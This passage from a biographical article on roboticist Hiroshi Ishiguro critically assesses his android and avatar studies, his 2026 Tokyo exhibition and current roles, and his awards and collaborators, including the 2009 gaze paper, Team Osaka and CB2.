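These results look better than they are. The researchers excluded 15 of the 118 respondents because Yui had malfunctioned during their conversation, although malfunctions are part of using such a robot. Nobody made a video call during the study, so people had to compare Yui with video calls from memory. Of the operators, 30.8% thought Yui was worse than a video call.

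Delay may be part of the trouble. In the laboratory, Yui's jaw moved 0.38 seconds after the operator's, but the voice took 1.12 seconds to come out, probably because software was altering it to suit the android. Yui's lips would then move about three quarters of a second before its words were heard. Delaying the lips to match the voice would fix this, but the conversation would still be slow.

The most interesting result for Ishiguro's change of direction is that only 3 of the 35 people who already knew the operator (8.6%) felt strongly that Yui conveyed the operator's emotions and intentions, compared with 5 of the 14 (35.7%) who were meeting the operator for the first time. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 30, and the researchers compared the groups on more than one question, so it may not hold up. But it would make sense, because friends can compare the android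 with how the operator normally looks and sounds, and strangers can't. If so, an avatar meant for anyone will work better at a shop counter than between a grandmother and her granddaughter.

### The Tokyo exhibition and Ishiguro's 2026 statements

In the summer of 2026, an updated version of the pavilion, Future of Life+, went to MoN Takanawa, a new museum in Tokyo. It was due to run from 25 July to 26 September, according to the museum's release about a visit by the Expo's mascot, *「いのちの未来＋」会場にて 9月5日・6日ミャクミャク グリーティング開催！* (2026). Earlier announcements gave the closing date as 25 September. In MoN Takanawa's *The Expo 2025 Osaka, Kansai, Japan Experience Arrives in Tokyo* (2026), Ishiguro said he had made the pavilion to get people thinking about how to choose the new technologies that will enter their lives. The Tokyo version added a scenario in which androids discuss such choices.

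Visitors with an extra ticket could also talk to an android of the novelist Natsume Soseki, who died in 1916. MoN Takanawa's *万博のあの体験、ついに東京へ。* (2026) ("The Expo Experience Comes to Tokyo at Last") presents it as an autonomous android that answers questions about Soseki in its own words. The android comes closer to the grandmother's choice than any avatar does, because it has no operator and copies someone who has died. Soseki is also a much easier case, because no living visitor knew him well enough to notice what was missing.

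Ishiguro has a new grant to take this work further. NII lists it as running from fiscal 2026 to 2028, for conversational robots that build social relationships and emulate a personality.

His public statements in 2026 were more cautious than his exhibitions. In the March talk in Osaka, he said that people must make sure robots and AI serve peace. According to a June column in *DIGITIMES Taiwan*, he told the Humanoids Summit in Tokyo that Japan's decades of robot research had produced no killer application. The reported remark fits the record of AVITA, the avatar company he heads, where the product that sells is an animated character on a screen.

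### Roles in late 2026

| Role | Latest confirmation |
|---|---|
| Professor, Graduate School of Engineering Science, Osaka University | NII, 2026 |
| Project manager, Moonshot Goal 1 | JST, November 2026 |
| Visiting director, Future of Life Laboratory, ATR | MoN Takanawa, June 2026 |
| Visiting director, Hiroshi Ishiguro Laboratories, and fellow, ATR | Osaka University, March 2026 |
| President, AVITA | Osaka University, March 2026 |

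The entries for March come from the programme for his Osaka talk, Osaka University's *阪大万博トークイベントFinal* ("Osaka University Expo Talk Event Final").

The Future of Life Laboratory seems to be separate from ATR's Hiroshi Ishiguro Laboratories rather than a new name for them, although the exhibition's press releases name only the former. ATR's organisation chart in the anniversary history shows the two separately, and in January 2026 ATR's president, Tohru Asami, still called Ishiguro director of the Hiroshi Ishiguro Laboratories in his New Year *Greeting*. The Future of Life Laboratory's job is to preserve the pavilion's work and put on android exhibitions. ATR (2026) records that a vice-minister of education and science visited the laboratory in May.

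Ishiguro has also served on the standards committee of the AI World Society, an initiative of the Michael Dukakis Institute. His 2026 biographies from Osaka University and MoN Takanawa don't include this role, so he may no longer hold it.

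## Honors and collaborators

Osaka University's database of researchers lists 70 awards and 1,392 papers for Ishiguro, an average of about 40 papers a year over the 35 years since his first. Most of the papers have co-authors, and many of the awards went to teams.

A few awards appear twice among the 70 entries, so the number of separate awards is closer to 65. The entries fall into six groups based on what the judges were assessing.

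| Kind of award | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers, talks and videos | 29 | Robotics Society of Japan paper award, 2001; best papers at the Human-Robot Interaction conference, 2007 and 2009 |
| Team Osaka's football robots | 16 | RoboCup Best Humanoid, 2004 to 2008 |
| Art, television and advertising | 13 | Ars Electronica, 2009, 2011 and 2018; Cannes Lions, 2015 |
| Public bodies and foundations | 5 | Osaka Cultural Award, 2011; education and science minister's prize, 2015; Dubai's knowledge award, 2015 |
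| His own employers | 5 | ATR Foundation Day Award, 2001, 2004 and 2005 |
| Records and rankings | 2 | Guinness World Records, 2008 |

The Nobel Prize organisation's biography of Ishiguro mentions only the three public honors in the fourth row. These went to him personally and show that governments value his work as a whole. The research prizes are better evidence of scientific quality, because reviewers usually gave them for a particular piece of work.

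### Research prizes and the 2009 best paper

Of the 29 research entries, 25 name more than one person. Ishiguro is listed first in only one of those, a 2008 lecture with Norihiro Hagita, and is usually listed near the end. In engineering, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the head of the laboratory is listed near the end.

Ishiguro was the fourth of five authors on *Footing In Human-Robot Conversations* (Mutlu, Shiwa and colleagues, 2009), the best paper of the 2009 Human-Robot Interaction conference. The first author, Bilge Mutlu, was at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other three worked at ATR. The team asked whether a robot could settle who takes part in a conversation merely by where it looks. "Footing" is the sociologist Erving Goffman's word for the role each person has in a conversation.

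The researchers first watched men talk in groups of three and measured where the speaker looked. When he was addressing one man while the other stood by, he looked at his listener 76% of the time, at the bystander 8%, and at the surroundings for the rest. Robovie then used the same proportions, which came from a single speaker in the group that talked most fluently.

Robovie played a travel agent and offered 36 pairs of male students trips to Spain and Turkey. It used the same script each time, but it addressed both men in some pairs and only one in the rest, where it either gave the other man a greeting and a few short glances or ignored him completely.

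The robot offered 311 turns to speak, and the men took 302 of them (97%). In six of the other nine cases, the man passed his turn to his partner, sometimes because he felt awkward that the robot was ignoring the other man. Men whom the robot ignored liked it less, and men whom it addressed felt more strongly that they belonged to a group. The addressed men also said they had paid more attention, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they remembered. Out of eight questions about the trip, the addressed men answered an average of 3.2 correctly, the bystanders 3.8 and the ignored men 2.8.

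The 97% is less impressive than it looks, since most people answer when someone looks at them and asks a question. The silence of the other men is stronger evidence that gaze worked, because after the greetings they spoke only when a partner gave them a turn to speak. There is weaker evidence that the short glances affected liking, since bystanders liked the robot more than ignored men did, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.05). An experimenter also triggered each of the robot's lines, so the study tested gaze and not whether the robot could follow a conversation.

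Mutlu and his co-authors don't record who did what, but the experiment followed earlier research on robot gaze with American participants, and Mutlu went on to lead *Conversational Gaze Mechanisms for Humanlike Robots* (Mutlu, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), which also covers how gaze marks the structure of speech. Ishiguro was again a co-author. The 2009 prize probably reflects the research group he helped to build, with a robot that visitors could use, more than his own part in this experiment.

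Takayuki Kanda, who shares seven of the 70 entries, led much of the interaction research at ATR, including Robovie's trial in a primary school. In 2012 he and Ishiguro published a book on the field.

Hagita shares eleven entries with Ishiguro. He directed the ATR laboratory where Ishiguro was a group leader, won public grants for it and worked on international standards. His idea was the "network robot", in which robots, phones, wearable computers and surrounding sensors work together. This is similar to Ishiguro's distributed vision but uses more kinds of device.

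### What his titles mean

ATR gives the title of fellow to researchers with a high reputation in Japan and abroad whose future work looks promising. A committee of ATR members and outsiders elects them. ATR's page lists only seven fellows since 2004, including Hagita. Ishiguro was appointed on 27 January 2010, slightly before the April date in Osaka University's database.

ATR's reasons for choosing him included Robovie's trials in schools, museums, stations and shopping malls, the founding of android science, and the Geminoid. ATR also cited Guinness World Records and his 26th place in a 2007 ranking of living geniuses by Synectics, a British consultancy.

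The last of these is weak support for a scientific title. According to Gulf News' *Clever Idea*, Synectics surveyed 4,000 people and asked each to nominate ten geniuses. Six experts on creativity and innovation then ranked 100 of the nominees on five criteria, including popular acclaim. A researcher whose robots are often on television has an advantage in such a survey.

Osaka University has used the English title "distinguished professor" for two different honors. The first, announced in Osaka University (2013), went to ten professors for up to three years and came with an allowance. A committee that included outsiders chose Ishiguro for his research on robotics and human-robot interaction. He held the title from July 2013 to June 2016.

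The second title, *eiyo kyōju*, began in April 2017; the first was *tokubetsu kyōju*. Osaka University (2017) lists 27 recipients. Of these, 25 qualified through major prizes or national honors, while Ishiguro and the engineering professor Masahiro Miura qualified because they had held the earlier title. Ishiguro's present title is therefore based mostly on the 2013 committee's judgment.

His most notable honor since 2020 is an honorary doctorate from the Faculty of Arts at Aarhus University in Denmark, awarded in September 2021. According to the university's *Honorary doctorate 2021* (2021), its researchers in "robophilosophy" had used his robots since 2012. Nielson (2021) reported for the university that each of its five faculties honors one person a year with whom Aarhus already has a history of collaboration.

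Osaka University's database does not list the doctorate. The newest award it lists is a best-paper prize from December 2020, for a paper with Jiaqi Shi as first author. Ishiguro's biography at SEMICON Taiwan, a semiconductor trade fair, includes his Expo role but no honor later than the one from Aarhus.

### Team Osaka

Team Osaka won the Best Humanoid Award five years running at RoboCup, an international contest whose organisers hope robots will beat the human world champions at football by 2050. How much Ishiguro contributed to those wins is unclear.

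The team grew out of Osaka's industrial policy. Its manager, Yohei Akazawa, ran a company that made parts for trains and aircraft. Akazawa (2007) recalls that the city's factories were losing work to China and that its government wanted small firms to move into robots. The city chose three firms from those that applied, and researchers from Osaka University joined them. Behnke (2006), reviewing the contest in a German AI journal, names the firms as Vstone, Systec Akazawa and Robo Garage, and also lists ATR.

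Within ten months they had built VisiON, a robot 39 cm tall that walked on two legs, kicked a ball and stood up after a fall, all without outside control. It had an omnidirectional sensor on its head, which fits Ishiguro's early speciality, though Akazawa doesn't credit the sensor to anyone. Vstone credits Tomotaka Takahashi of Robo Garage with designing the 2008 robot's new head, and says another firm, Cross Effect, helped make the body lighter and tougher.

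VisiON won at its first attempt, in Lisbon in 2004, when the humanoid league had about ten teams. The league had 20 the next year, and VisiON kept winning. The RoboCup Humanoid League credits the 2004 to 2006 wins to Osaka University and companies in the city, and the 2007 and 2008 wins to Vstone alone. Osaka University's database lists all five among Ishiguro's awards. A biography from the Wheeler Centre, an arts organisation in Melbourne, credits him with four of them and doesn't mention the team.

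These awards show that the consortium was very good at building small robots that could walk, see and play without help. The awards have little to do with how people respond to robots, which was the subject of most of Ishiguro's research at the time.

### The child robot CB2

Newspapers credited the 2007 robot CB2 (Child-Robot with Biomimetic Body) to someone other than Ishiguro. Its builders wanted it to move like a child between one and three years old. The Japan Times' *Toddler robot a learning tool* (2007) describes it as 1.3 m tall, with 56 actuators and 197 touch sensors. JST's *Development of research platforms* explains that its childlike body and soft skin were meant to encourage close contact with people. Researchers could then study how the robot developed if people helped it as they would a toddler.

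The Japan Times named Osaka professor Minoru Asada as the project's leader, and IndustryWeek's *Japanese Child Robot Mimicks Infant Learning* called CB2 his team's invention. Asada directed the whole programme, which GESDA's *Minoru Asada* (2025) dates to 2005–2012. It brought together engineers, psychologists and brain researchers to study how children learn. One aim was for CB2 to sort a mother's many facial expressions into basic groups such as happiness and sadness.

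However, *CB2* (Minato, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2007), the paper that introduced the robot, credits one group within the programme with developing it. Ishiguro and Asada both co-wrote the paper. The Kyushu Institute of Technology's page *52DOFs Humanoid Robot driven by Pneumatic Actuators* lists it beside a 2008 study of motor learning by Shuhei Ikemoto, Takashi Minato and Ishiguro, who examined what happens when a person physically helps a robot to move and each affects the other's behaviour at the same time.

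### The people behind the androids

Minato, first author on the CB2 paper, also worked on Ishiguro's androids and avatars. The latest of their joint papers, from 2025, compares how people in Dubai and Japan judged a robotic avatar. Minato shares four of the award entries.

Shuichi Nishio shares none of Ishiguro's honors, although he was first author of the two 2007 papers on Geminoid HI-1 that set out the idea and tested it on Ishiguro's daughter. Guinness World Records recognised Geminoid and Repliee Q2 as the first lifelike androids, and the database lists that honor under Ishiguro alone. An entry that names only Ishiguro therefore doesn't mean he worked alone.

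This is also true of the prizes for Matsukoroid, an android copy of the Japanese television personality Matsuko Deluxe. Three entries from 2015 name the android or its Nippon Television programme, and three more advertising prizes from that year are probably for the same work. Advertising juries reward how well a work catches an audience's attention, and a television programme needs writers, a crew and a star. The database gives Ishiguro's role more exactly for an android of the comic storyteller Katsura Beicho, listing him as supervisor.

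In 2011, Ishiguro and the playwright Oriza Hirata shared an honorary mention from Ars Electronica, an art and technology festival in Linz, for android theatre, in which Hirata directed androids alongside human actors. A play suits an android because every line is scripted in advance, so the machine can seem to take part in a conversation without understanding it.

Mindar, a preaching android at the Buddhist temple Kodai-ji in Kyoto, has the same advantage because it delivers a prepared sermon. Ishiguro and other Osaka roboticists designed the android with the temple's staff.

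### Dialogue robots and former colleagues

Yuichiro Yoshikawa of Osaka University is now Ishiguro's most frequent partner in research on robots that hold conversations. He co-authored 17 of the 24 newest papers in the database, which date from March 2024 to April 2025. Ishiguro is not the first author of any of the 24.

Several of these papers are about using multiple robots at once. Yoshikawa, Ishiguro and their colleagues studied whether people are more easily persuaded when other robots are present, and whether robots that agree with each other can change a person's mind. Kazuki Sakai led a 2024 trial in which one operator supervised several partly automatic robots that recommended souvenirs in different places, which is close to what the Moonshot project needs.

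Many researchers also contributed to that conversation research. *Communicative intelligent systems towards a human-machine symbiotic society*, a 2021 project report in NII's KAKEN grants database, lists seven researchers besides Ishiguro, including Yoshikawa, Minato and Tatsuya Kawahara of Kyoto University, who led the listening study that used Erica.

Some of Ishiguro's former colleagues now direct their own research. Takahiro Miyashita, who worked on Team Osaka's robots, headed a department in Hagita's laboratory in 2012, according to NII. He now directs an ATR institute that has three laboratories and works on human-robot interaction and cybernetic avatars. Christian Becker-Asano, a finalist with Kanda and Ishiguro for an entertainment-robot award in 2010, later worked on the android studies in Stuttgart.
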